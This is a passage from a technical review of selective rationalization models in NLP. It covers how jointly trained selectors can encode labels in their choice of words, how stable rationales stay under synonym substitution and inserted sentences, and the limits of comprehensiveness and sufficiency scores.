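Two other jointly trained methods, which penalise each selected pixel instead of fixing the number of pixels, showed a smaller gap. INVASE got 93.1% of the digits right, while the separate classifier got 50.3% right from INVASE's selections. For BASE-X, the figures were 92.8% and 56.9%. For some images of a 1 or a 7, BASE-X selected only a few pixels or none. When it selected none, the classifier had no pixel values to use and could learn about the digit only from the fact that the selection was empty.

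### Why the joint objective favours a code

Lemma 1 of Jethani and colleagues explains why a single pixel can be enough. Suppose that

- the input has $D$ features (pixels or words) and there are $K$ classes, with $K \le D$,
- the input fully determines the label, with no noise, and
- selector and classifier train jointly, with a penalty that grows with the number of selected features.

Then the best possible solution never selects more than one feature.

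The proof relies on having enough masks to assign a different one to each class. One mask keeps no features and $D$ masks keep exactly one, so $D + 1$ masks are available, which is enough. Because there is no noise, the full input determines the class, and the selector can output the mask assigned to it. The classifier can then predict perfectly by mapping each mask back to its class. Selecting more features would increase the penalty without improving the predictions.

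Beer reviews with two classes need even less. The selector could keep nothing from a positive review and one word from a negative one.

Real labels are noisy, but a related lemma covers that case by letting each mask represent a set of class probabilities. A 145-word review has 10,586 possible masks that select at most two words, enough to encode the probability of a positive label in steps of about 0.0001, whatever those words are.

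The lemma implies that a perfect search would end at a code even without a chance imbalance to amplify, such as the one in the full-stop example. But training often stops short of the optimum that the lemma describes. The lemma also assumes that the classifier can see the mask, as it can when a blank marks each dropped word. If the model deletes the dropped words and closes the gaps, the classifier can no longer see their positions. It still receives the selected words and their number, and either can serve as a code.

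### Inputs that decide which other inputs matter

Jethani and colleagues also describe a less obvious omission. Suppose a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin shows whether the heart is injured. If the result is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the patient's prospects. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. The troponin result is a *control-flow feature*, an input that matters only because it determines which other inputs matter.

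Lemma 2 concerns labels that come from a decision tree of this kind, in which each branch ends in a different set of features that determine the label's probabilities. Under joint training with a penalty on the number of features, the preferred solution then leaves out the control-flow features.

Jethani and colleagues prove this by comparing two selectors. One keeps every feature that the tree uses for the patient, including troponin. The other keeps only the features at the end of the branch, such as the heart images. Each branch has its own set of features, so the selection identifies the branch and the classifier predicts equally well with either selector. The selector that leaves out troponin has the lower penalty. If two branches used the same features in opposite ways, the selection would no longer identify the branch, and leaving out the control-flow feature could make the predictions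 worse.

The proof compares only these two selectors. By the reasoning behind Lemma 1, a pure code could be shorter than either, and it might use the troponin result as one of its arbitrary signals. The comparison establishes that a selector gains no accuracy by showing the control-flow feature and incurs a penalty for it.

In experiments, jointly trained models often left the feature out, but not always. Jethani and colleagues built three artificial datasets with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others set the label's probability. The three joint methods selected the eleventh feature in 24% to 62% of cases, whereas the lemma predicts 0%. They attribute this to incomplete training in INVASE and to the feature limit in L2X, since leaving a feature out brings no benefit while the model is under that limit. The highest rate, 61.5%, fits that explanation because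 it came from L2X on the dataset where every branch needs four features and the limit was five.

The omission could not be detected from accuracy. On that dataset, INVASE selected the control-flow feature in only 37.6% of cases but still predicted 80.6% of labels correctly, compared with 79.6% for a method that always selected the feature.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, use one definition to cover two seemingly different problems, the location of a pixel and the omission of troponin.

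Let $v$ be a set of positions in the text and $x_v$ the words at those positions. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector keeps exactly the positions in $v$, and 0 if it keeps anything else. A selector *encodes* if, for some selections $v$ with words $a$ that together have a probability above zero,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a,$$

which means that the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once the words $a$ are known.

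To test whether a selector encodes, we can take all the texts that have the words $a$ at the positions $v$ and split them by whether the selector kept exactly those words or something else. If the labels are distributed differently in the two groups, the selector encodes.

Puli and colleagues prove that encoding occurs only if the selected words leave uncertain whether the selector would choose them, and the fact that it did is informative about the label. A selector that always keeps the first ten words doesn't encode, because it always makes the same choice. A selector that chooses by coin flip doesn't encode either, because its choice is unrelated to the label. Without encoding, a prediction from the explanation is the same as a prediction from the selected words' values, a property Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get".

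Selections that look reasonable can also meet the definition. One example is the earlier model that keeps the phrase about the beer's pleasant colour only when the review contains "delicious". Among reviews with this phrase in the same place, the ones where the selector keeps it all contain "delicious", so they probably have higher ratings for look as well. The selection therefore encodes, even though the phrase is a good reason for the rating.

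The definition is very strict when applied to text. Suppose a selector keeps every word on a published list of praise and criticism. If it keeps only "good", the review contains no other word from the list, such as "awful". Reviews with "good" as their only listed word are probably more positive than all reviews with "good" in that place, so even this transparent selector encodes. Puli and colleagues do not discuss such a case, but it follows from their definition. A reader who knows the list can work out what the absence of other words means, but a neural selector has no such list. It therefore matters how much a selector encodes and whether a reader could decode it, as well as whether it encodes at all.

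The label $y$ can be the label in the data or a model's output, depending on which one the selection should explain.

### Position, prediction and control flow

Puli and colleagues discuss three types of encoding.

In *position-based encoding*, the positions of the selected inputs carry the information, and their values are irrelevant. The single pixel is an example. For text, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a selector that outputs a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. A person reading the rationale will at least notice that something is wrong.

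*Prediction-based encoding* is harder to notice. The selector first works out the label, then picks words that would suggest this label to anyone who read them alone. Puli and colleagues illustrate it with reviews of two forms, which allow four texts:

- "My day was terrible, but the movie was good."
- "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great."
- "The movie was not great, but the day was not great."
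- "The movie was terrible, but the day was not great."

In the second review, "not great" makes the verdict on the film negative. But the selector keeps "terrible", which describes the day, because that word is usually the stronger sign of a bad review. Suppose that the four texts are equally common and that the selector keeps "terrible" only after it has classified the film review as negative. Three of the texts have "terrible" as their fourth word, and two of those three are negative about the film. A text with "terrible" in that position therefore has a 67% probability of being a negative review, which rises to 100% if the selector has kept the word.

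This is the statistical side of what Jacovi and Goldberg call a dominant selector. It also works on real film reviews. Hsia and colleagues had a classifier read each review and predict its label, then kept the ten words most typical of that label, based on how often each word appears under either label in the training data. The selection used the predicted label but no information about how the classifier had reached it. A separate classifier trained on randomly masked reviews got 83.7% of the labels right from these words, compared with 92.5% for the classifier that read the full reviews. Because the ordinary meanings of the words fit the label, it is hard to tell from the rationale that the label was predicted before the words were chosen.

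In *marginal encoding*, the selector uses a control-flow feature to choose what to show but doesn't show the feature itself. Puli and colleagues tested for this with reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." Half of the templates end instead with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", which makes the movie resplendent and the day hollow.

They asked Llama 3, an open language model, for each review's sentiment about the film and the words behind its answer. It gave only "hollow" for the version ending in "That is it" and only "resplendent" for the reversed version. In more than 70% of the reviews, it picked the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. They had instructed it to include all the words it had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible, which may have encouraged the omission.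 Llama 3 reads the whole review and answers in the same step, so it is not a rationale model, but the definition applies to any method that selects words.

### A worked example with three bits

Puli and colleagues use a small example with easily computed probabilities. The input consists of three independent bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. The selector may show only one bit. It shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, so it always shows the bit that the label usually equals, and never $c$.

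When $a = 1$, $c$ is 1 in half of the cases, and the label is then 1 with probability 0.9. In the other half, the label follows $b$, which is unrelated to $a$, so the probability that the label is 1 is 0.5. Averaged over both halves, the probability is 0.7.

| What one knows | Probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|
| $a = 1$ | 0.7 |
| $a = 1$, and the selector showed $a$ | 0.9 |
| $a = 1$, and the selector showed $b$ | 0.5 |

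For a fixed value of $a$, the label still depends on whether the selector showed $a$, so the selector encodes. Someone who always sees $a$ and guesses that the label equals the bit they see will be right 70% of the time. Someone who uses the same rule but sees whichever bit the selector shows will be right 90% of the time. The extra 20 points come from the selector's choice.

*Mutual information* measures how much this choice adds. It is the average drop in uncertainty about the label when one learns $E_v$ in addition to the bit's value. Let $H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ be the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, measured in nats, where one bit is 0.69 nats. Then

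$$H(0.7) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.9) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.5) = 0.611 - 0.163 - 0.347 \approx 0.10.$$

Learning the value of $a$ lowers the uncertainty by 0.08 nats, from 0.693 to 0.611. Knowing whether the selector showed $a$ is therefore slightly more informative than knowing its value. In the experiment with Llama 3, Puli and colleagues estimated a similar dependence of 0.11.

The mask in this example is equivalent to $c$, and the label is 1 half of the time whether $c$ is 0 or 1. A network trained to predict the label from the mask alone would therefore do no better than chance and would miss the encoding. Jacovi and Goldberg tested trained rationale models using only the masks, so their test can find position-based codes but not this kind.

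Leaving out $c$ misleads people about what the label depends on. If they see "$a = 1$" with a predicted label of 1, they may conclude that the other two bits don't matter here. But if $b = 0$, changing $c$ alone from 1 to 0 lowers the probability of label 1 from 0.9 to 0.1.

Comparing several explanations doesn't help either, as Puli and colleagues show with a noise-free version. Let $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. With $c = 0$ the selector shows $b = 1$ and the label is 1, while with $c = 1$ it shows $a = 0$ and the label is 0. Both $a$ and $b$ stay the same, so neither can explain why the label changed.

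A selector that shows $c$ together with the bit that applies doesn't encode, because the explanation includes the value of $c$, which determines which other bit the selector shows. But this explanation has two bits instead of one, and in joint training the second bit increases the penalty without improving accuracy.

### Which designs leave the channel open

The selector's choice of words can act as a code for the label only if that choice depends on informative words the selector leaves out and the classifier has learned what the choice means. Training the two jointly allows and rewards both.

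Jethani and colleagues propose training the classifier separately, which they say eliminates the possibility of encoding. In their method, REAL-X, the classifier learns from random selections that keep each feature with probability 0.5. The selector then learns to choose features from which this classifier predicts well. Since the random selections don't depend on the label, the classifier can't learn that a location stands for a digit. REAL-X was right on 93.8% of the digit images, and the separate classifier reached 86.7% accuracy on REAL-X's selections, compared with 11.4% on L2X's. On the three artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature every time.

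Puli and colleagues found that the problem can return when the explanation has to be short. They limited REAL-X to one feature on simulated data similar to the three-bit example, and its choice matched marginal encoding on at least 80% of inputs. They also tested it on images made of four patches, where the colour of one side decides which of two animal pictures determines the label, and its choice matched marginal encoding on every image.

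The three-bit example helps reconcile these results. The following calculation, which neither paper reports, applies the objective of REAL-X to that example. A classifier trained on random selections gives a probability of 0.7 when shown only $a = 1$, and 0.9 when also shown $c = 1$. Showing $c$ lowers the average loss from 0.441 to 0.325, so the selector shows it as long as the penalty per feature is below 0.116. Between 0.116 and 0.252 the selector shows only the bit that applies, and above 0.252 it shows nothing. In joint training, the classifier learns to give 0.9 from the single bit, so the selector leaves out $c$ at any penalty above zero. Separate training on random selections therefore rewards the selector for revealing control-flow features, but a tight limit on length can outweigh that reward.

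REAL-X also does little to prevent prediction-based encoding. Its selector reads the whole text, and its objective rewards selecting the words from which the classifier most confidently predicts the right label. In the four film reviews, the selected word may well be "terrible", whatever it describes. This too is inferred from the objective, not shown by experiment.

In Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH, the classifier trains on the real selector's choices, not random ones, so it can learn any code they contain. A position-based code like the one for digits is unlikely to develop because the selector gets no feedback from the classifier. Marginal encoding is still possible, since the importance score for "hollow" can depend on the sentence at the end of the review. If "hollow" scores high and "reverse" scores low, the selection encodes, and the classifier learns to be as confident as if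 it had read both sentences. Whether this happens may depend on the scoring method. Jain and colleagues measured accuracy, readability and how well people could predict the label from the rationales, but none of these measurements would show whether encoding occurs.

A fixed selection rate, such as 20% of every text, prevents the selector from encoding the label in the number of words it keeps, at least among texts of equal length. When lengths differ, the number of selected words reveals the text's length, which may be related to the label. The selector can also encode the label in which words it keeps. L2X selected exactly one pixel from every image, and the selector in the three-bit example always shows exactly one bit. A 145-word review has about $10^{24}$ different selections of 20 words. If the 20 words must be consecutive, 126 selections remain, still far more than the two needed to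 distinguish two labels.

A fixed rate does remove the incentive to leave out control-flow features until the limit is reached, since an extra word carries no penalty before then. L2X often selected them when its limit allowed more words than it needed. When the limit is too small for all the relevant words, Puli and colleagues' results for REAL-X suggest that a selector leaves out the control-flow features first.

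Selecting whole sentences, as A2R does, rules out rationales that are a lone comma or hyphen. It also keeps control-flow features like "not" together with the words they modify, so the selector can't keep those words and omit the "not". But the choice between sentences can still carry the label. If the selector has already classified a mixed ten-sentence review as negative, it can keep the one complaint, and a jointly trained classifier will learn to treat that complaint as decisive.

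A selector can still encode the label when it selects larger units, such as whole sentences. In the reviews with reversed adjectives, both adjectives are in the opening sentence, so a selector limited to one sentence can no longer pick only the adjective that applies. If it always keeps the opening sentence, it doesn't encode the label, but the classifier can't tell which adjective describes the film. If it keeps the opening sentence when the film is good and the closing sentence otherwise, the classifier can predict every label perfectly from the position of the selected sentence. The selection is then a position-based code, even though it consists of complete, readable sentences. None of these papers tests sentence selection for encoding, but by the reasoning of Lemma 1, joint training would favour this code.

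## What happens to rationales when a sentence is reworded

Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in sentences from film reviews with words that should keep the meaning the same, then reran the selector. They reason that people who understand a selector should at least be able to tell how it responds to such small changes.

### One word at a time

Two rationale models were trained on the five-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The first, which uses HardKuma masks, predicted 47.3% of the test labels correctly while selecting 24.9% of the words. The second, the coin-flip design from 2016, predicted 43.3% correctly while selecting 23.1% of the words. In the HardKuma model, a word counts as selected if its mask value is above zero.

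A program then reworded the test sentences by replacing one noun, verb or adjective at a time:

1. It hides the word and has BERT propose 30 candidates for the gap, so that the new sentence sounds natural.
2. It looks up the hidden word in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and collects the synonyms for each of the word's senses.
3. If BERT's candidates include any of these synonyms, the program uses the one that BERT ranks highest. If not, it leaves the word alone.

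Many of the replacements are harmless, such as "slice" for "piece" or "usage" for "use", but others change the meaning or break the grammar. The program accepts synonyms for any sense of a word, so "accelerated speed and volume" became "accelerated speed and mass". Another replacement produced "This road movie give you emotional whiplash". Zheng and colleagues print 14 examples of changed rationales, and in four of them the new verb does not agree with its subject. Such errors are probably rare in the training data, so bad grammar may cause part of the measured instability.

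Five graduate students checked 20 replacements each and judged that 91 of the 100 kept the sentiment. Zheng and colleagues also report that the original rationale was still adequate for all 91. But on the form printed in their paper, students were to answer the question about the rationale only if the prediction should change, so they may never have answered it for these 91 sentences.

### How often the rationale changed, and where

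The analysis covers only replacements after which the model still predicted the same label. Among these, the rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for the HardKuma model and 22.6% for the coin-flip model. The table shows how many words entered or left the rationale:

| Words that entered or left | HardKuma | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 77.4% |
| 1 | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
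| 4 or more | 0.2% | 0% |

At these selection rates, the average rationale has about four words. When a rationale changed, it usually gained or lost only one word.

The models differ more in where the changes happen. In the coin-flip model, 78.3% of the changes involve the replaced word itself, which is understandable, since a selector may well keep "strong" and drop "solid". In the HardKuma model, only 29.6% do, and the rest involve words that are the same in both versions of the sentence. Combined with the table, these shares mean that 100 replacements lead to about 30 changes at other words in the HardKuma model, but only about 5 in the coin-flip model.

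For example, HardKuma's rationale for "If nothing else, this movie introduces a promising, unusual kind of psychological horror" changes when "form" replaces "kind", although neither word has anything to do with whether the film is good. The coin-flip model's rationale for a sentence that calls a film "a triumph for its maverick director" changes when "tale" replaces "story" earlier in the sentence.

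When replacing a word changes whether other words are selected for the rationale, those words tend to be near the replacement, and the typical distance hardly grows with sentence length. Zheng and colleagues infer that both selectors rely mostly on local information. The distances are about twice as large for the HardKuma model, though, and changes five or more words away are common. The instability is spread across many sentences. Most have at least one replacement that changes the rationale, and very few are highly unstable.

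Some parts of speech seem less stable than others. In the coin-flip model, verbs make up 30.2% of the changes but only 16.6% of the rationale words, and nouns make up 42.7% of the changes and 33.6% of the rationale words. Adjectives (20.6% of changes, 30.6% of rationale words) and adverbs (2.4% and 12.9%) look more stable, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the sentiment these words carry. That explanation is doubtful for adverbs, because the program was not meant to replace them and most changes in this model happen at the replaced word, so they had little opportunity to change. The HardKuma model was also unstable on words like determiners and prepositions, which usually carry little sentiment.

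Zheng and colleagues suggest that the more accurate model may be less stable because of a trade-off between performance and interpretability. Two trained models are too few to establish such a trade-off. Part of the gap may also come from the counting rule, which counts a full change even when a word's HardKuma value moves only from zero to a small fraction.

### Predicting the selector from examples

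Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people can learn how a selector behaves. The participants, graduate students who knew machine learning, each first saw ten real examples of a sentence before and after rewording, with the selected words in bold. They then answered 20 questions. In each, they saw another sentence pair with two possible sets of selections, one real and one mismatched, and had to pick the real one.

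Participants got 45 of 80 answers right (56%), where guessing would give 50%. Each participant answered 20 questions, which implies that there were four of them. Some looked for clues in grammar or unusual word choice, and one comment mentions "lots of guessing".

The 95% interval around 56% runs from roughly 45% to 67%, so the result is compatible with guessing but also with a modest ability to predict the selector. If participants' true accuracy were 60%, a study with 80 answers would have only a little over a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference from guessing. Even this estimate treats the 80 answers as independent, although each person gave 20 of them.

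The participants also had only ten examples to learn from and couldn't try sentences of their own. The study gives some reason to doubt that a user would learn how the selector chooses words from a handful of rationales, but it doesn't show that this is impossible to learn.

### What a changed rationale shows

If rewording a sentence changes neither its meaning nor the model's prediction, it seems natural to expect the same rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the underlying assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation that changes when the input and output barely do is unfaithful. They list this as a working assumption in the field, without endorsing it, and note that it is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it.

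Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, think the assumption fails for neural networks, because a network may process two similar sentences quite differently. A faithful explanation should then change as well. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the process is unchanged, because with two classes even a model that guesses at random gives both versions the same label half the time.

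A HardKuma model trained on the two-class version of the same film sentences reached 85.6% accuracy while selecting 20% of the words. The researchers then searched for synonyms that would change the rationale as much as possible without changing the prediction. With 10% of the words replaced, the average F1 between the old and new rationales was 0.32, counting synonyms as the same word, and in 31.8% of the sentences the two rationales had no word in common. With 20% replaced, the F1 was 0.18, and 50.5% of the sentences had no overlap.

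For comparison, if a four-word rationale loses one word, its F1 with the original is 0.86. A deliberate search therefore finds much larger changes than the ordinary rewording in Zheng and colleagues' experiment usually produces, but we can't tell from the search how often such changes would happen without it.

Ju and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning had changed. This is hard to dispute for the classifier. If it received "promising" before the rewording and "unusual" afterwards, it used different words, and showing the same rationale both times would have been false. An unstable rationale can therefore be perfectly faithful when it is read as an explanation of the classifier.

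Rewording is a bigger problem for the whole-model reading. Suppose "form" replaces "kind", neither word is in the rationale, and the change brings some other word into it. The choice between the two words then affected what the classifier received, but a user can't see this from the rationale. The exclusion guarantee doesn't cover this dependence, which would occur in an ordinary trained model with no hand-written code. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often neither the original word nor its replacement was in the rationale, so it's unclear how common the problem is. They also kept only cases where the prediction stayed the same, so their results show an influence on the rationale, not on the predicted label.

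A rationale's stability is also weak evidence that it explains the prediction. Zheng and colleagues' one-or-two-word code would pass the stability test perfectly, because any rewording that doesn't change the hidden prediction doesn't change the mask. The transparent selector that works from a published list would do worse, because its rationale changes whenever an unlisted synonym replaces a listed word. Changes in whether the unreplaced words are selected are more informative, since a word list can't produce them.

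A yes-or-no mask can also exaggerate a small change in the selector's probabilities. If the selector keeps words with a probability above 0.5, and a rewording lowers the probability of "promising" from 0.51 to 0.49, the word disappears from the rationale. This seems most likely when two words are about equally useful and the length penalty leaves room for only one. Reporting the probabilities along with the masks would distinguish such near-ties from real reversals.

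Even if the students who checked the replacements found the old rationale adequate for all 91 sentences, this would only show which words a person could accept as support for the label. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. I therefore think the experiment is stronger evidence that selectors are hard to predict than that their rationales are unfaithful.

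### Adding a misleading sentence

Zheng and colleagues' two models are small, with designs from 2016 and 2019. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested two newer designs, VIB and SPECTRA, using one BERT network as the selector and another as the classifier. They added a sentence to each text instead of replacing a word, and asked whether the selector would protect the classifier by leaving the new sentence out.

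Adding a string of random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only 1 to 2 points. Sentences written to mislead lowered them more. One such sentence, added to a positive review of a beer's appearance, was "The tea looks horrible", which has no bearing on the beer. The table gives accuracy before and after the additions, averaged over additions at the start and end of the text. The task in FEVER is to decide whether a passage supports a claim, and the task in SQuAD is to answer a question about a passage, scored by F1. On FEVER, MultiRC and SQuAD, the selectors choose whole sentences.

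| Dataset | BERT on the full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |

The rationale models' scores fell less than the full-text model's on four of the five datasets, though they still fell about 20 points on SQuAD. On hotel reviews the rationale models did much worse, and SPECTRA scored close to chance.

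The wording of the added sentence explains much of the hotel result. When Chen and colleagues added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB's selector picked the adjective 98.5% of the time, but with "old" or "new" it did so only 50% of the time. In beer reviews, it picked "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea 20.5% of the time. The hotel selector apparently responds to "dirty" whatever the word describes, which works well enough on ordinary hotel reviews because they rarely describe the reviewer's car.

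Agreement with human-marked words barely reflected the failure. On hotel reviews, VIB's accuracy fell by about 35 points and SPECTRA's by about 43, but their F1 against the human marks fell only from 23.5 to 22.6 and from 19.5 to 18.3, respectively. One extra word can reverse the prediction while hardly changing the overlap with those marks.

The position of the misleading sentence also matters. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

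The rationale was of some use here as a warning. On FEVER, with the misleading sentence at the start, VIB was right 91.1% of the time when it selected the correct evidence and left out the misleading sentence, but 73.6% of the time when it selected the misleading sentence and left out the evidence. A user who notices an irrelevant sentence in the rationale therefore has good reason to distrust the prediction, a warning that users of a classifier without a selector don't get.

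Training the selector on human-marked rationales made VIB less robust on all three datasets where Chen and colleagues tried it. On MultiRC, this training raised F1 against human marks from 15.8 to 36.1, but the selector then picked the misleading sentence 58.7% of the time, up from 35.8%. Chen and colleagues had better results when they inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, this raised VIB's accuracy on texts with a misleading sentence from 82.6% to 87.0%, almost its level on unaltered texts.

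Chen and colleagues propose evaluating rationale models with such tests because the tests show how much the selection matters to the prediction. But a model with a dominant selector could also do well on them. A selector that first classifies the beer's appearance as good, and then passes on only praise, would leave out "horrible" too. Its model would resist the misleading sentence as well as one whose selector merely filters out irrelevant text.

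### Harder tests and newer networks

Inserted words can also change the rationale while the prediction stays the same. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for such words with full access to the models. They tested five rationale methods on five datasets, using both BERT and an older type of network. The selectors dropped words they had kept and selected inserted or meaningless ones instead, while accuracy mostly held steady.

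The BERT models generally lost more agreement with human marks than the older networks did, and they began to select more of the text. Training on human marks didn't prevent the rationales from shifting.

Two of the five methods, the shared encoder and the unequal learning rates, were remedies for degeneration. Zhang and colleagues still found that the shared-encoder model degenerated on 66.6% of the hotel reviews affected by the inserted words. A model may therefore select sensible words from ordinary reviews but meaningless ones from unusual input. Like the synonym search by Ju and colleagues, this is a worst-case test, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a reviewer chooses a different word.

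Models are available for repeating the plain rewording test. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) rebuilt several designs with BERT, including the original design and the shared encoder, and tried its own method on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two other pretrained networks.

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, reworded texts with WordNet synonyms for classifiers built on BERT and similar networks. Those classifiers have no selector, and the explanations come from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides credit for a prediction among the words. The stability score compares explanations of different texts with the same label. Two reviews can be positive for different reasons, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the explanations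 are unstable. Sakib and colleagues also acknowledge that the score includes noise from SHAP itself.

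## Scores based on deleting words and on agreement with people

If the rationale is the reason for a prediction, the model's confidence in that prediction should fall when the rationale is deleted and stay about the same when only the rationale is kept. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into scores for their benchmark, ERASER. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, calls both scores widely adopted. Many evaluations also report how well the rationale agrees with the words people marked.

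### Two subtractions

Let $r$ be the rationale of a text $x$, and $x \setminus r$ the complement. Let $j$ be the class that the model predicts from the full text, and $f_j(\cdot)$ the probability that it gives to this class for a given input. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_j(x) - f_j(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_j(x) - f_j(r).$$

Hsia and colleagues use a short film review as an example: "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the full review and 0.4 when the explanation's words are deleted, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If it gave 0.65 for those words alone, sufficiency would be 0.05.

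Higher comprehensiveness is better, but lower sufficiency is better, because a low value means the rationale alone preserves nearly all of the confidence. Since the name suggests the opposite, Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign, which turns 0.05 into −0.05 and makes higher values better. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the loss of confidence from 1 and would report 0.95. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) ignores confidence and counts only whether the predicted label changes. Deleting the rationale from the review changes the label to negative, and keeping only the rationale leaves it positive, so the review would get the best value, 1, on both scores.

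Many post-hoc methods rank words by importance instead of selecting some of them. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, or keep only those words, and average the results. They also score a random ranking for comparison. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random rankings, 0.129 for attention weights, and 0.187 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered texts.

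Comprehensiveness can never exceed the model's confidence in its prediction from the full text, so a less confident model has a lower maximum score. Scores also depend on what the model predicts when it is given no text. Carton and colleagues trained a network to find personal attacks in comments, and it predicted "no attack" for an empty text. For a harmless comment in which annotators had marked nothing, the empty rationale got a sufficiency of 0.971 on their scale, where 1 is best, and a comprehensiveness of 0.

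They address this by measuring both scores against the empty text. Suppose the model in the film review example gives "positive" a probability of 0.3 for an empty text. Deleting the whole review then lowers the probability by 0.4, and deleting only the rationale lowers it by 0.3, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The rationale alone gives a probability 0.35 higher than the empty text does, so normalised sufficiency is 0.35/0.4 = 0.875.

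### Scoring the classifier or the whole model

DeYoung and colleagues did not compute either score for rationale models. They call these models "inherently faithful", since we know which words the classifier read, and report only how well the rationales agree with human marks. Anyone who does want to compute the scores has to decide what $f$ stands for, because a rationale model contains two networks:

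| $f$ stands for | Full text | Rationale | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | The classifier reads every word | The classifier reads the rationale | The classifier reads the complement |
| The whole model | The selector picks the rationale, and the classifier reads it | The selector picks words from the rationale, and the classifier reads those | The selector picks words from the complement, and the classifier reads those |

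If $f$ is the classifier, the first column is a problem because the classifier has only ever received rationales as input. Its output for the full text is not the model's prediction and may be arbitrary. Replacing that output with the model's actual prediction, which the classifier made from the rationale, makes sufficiency $f_j(r) - f_j(r) = 0$. This is a perfect score for every text and every selector, including one that picks words at random.

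Comprehensiveness has no guaranteed value, but it is hard to interpret. The text left after deleting the rationale is usually several times as long as a rationale and lacks the kind of words the classifier learned from. If the classifier's confidence drops, the cause may be the missing evidence or just the unusual input.

A rationale that explains nothing can score almost perfectly on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, as the one-or-two-word code of Zheng and colleagues shows. Their selector signals a hidden verdict by keeping one word for "positive" and two for "negative", so from "pours flat but smells wonderful" it keeps only "pours". The remaining text, "flat but smells wonderful", has four words, but the classifier has only ever received one or two. If it treats any input longer than one word as negative, its confidence in "positive" drops to nearly zero when it is given the remaining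 text, and comprehensiveness is close to 1.

Scoring the whole model gives a better answer here. With "pours" deleted, the selector reads "flat but smells wonderful", its hidden classifier presumably still judges the text positive, and it keeps only "flat". The prediction stays the same, so comprehensiveness is about 0, which is correct because "pours" did not matter. The same test could expose the selector that decides on "negative" because of "Iran" and passes along "disappointed". If "disappointed" is deleted, "Iran" remains, and the model may well predict "negative" again from some other word.

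However, a low score for the whole model isn't proof of a hidden decision. If a review praises the beer's colour twice and the selector keeps one of the two phrases, it can pick the other once the first is deleted. The prediction then survives even though the first phrase was a good reason for it. The selector, too, was trained only on complete reviews, so a review with words deleted is unlike its training data. Whole-model sufficiency can also mislead, because a selector that has learned to keep about 10% of the words may keep only two words of a 20-word rationale, and this second cut may change the prediction.

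Comprehensiveness figures for rationale models are comparable only if the papers scored the same part of the model. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* states that it measures faithfulness with respect to the classifier, so its figure of 0.210 for the two-network design on film reviews gives little information about why the selector chose the words it did.

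### Unfamiliar inputs and two repairs

Ordinary classifiers have the opposite problem. They learn from full texts, so both the rationale alone and the complement are out-of-distribution inputs. An experiment on photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this can distort a score. Their network recognised 76.68% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the first network couldn't use it in that form.

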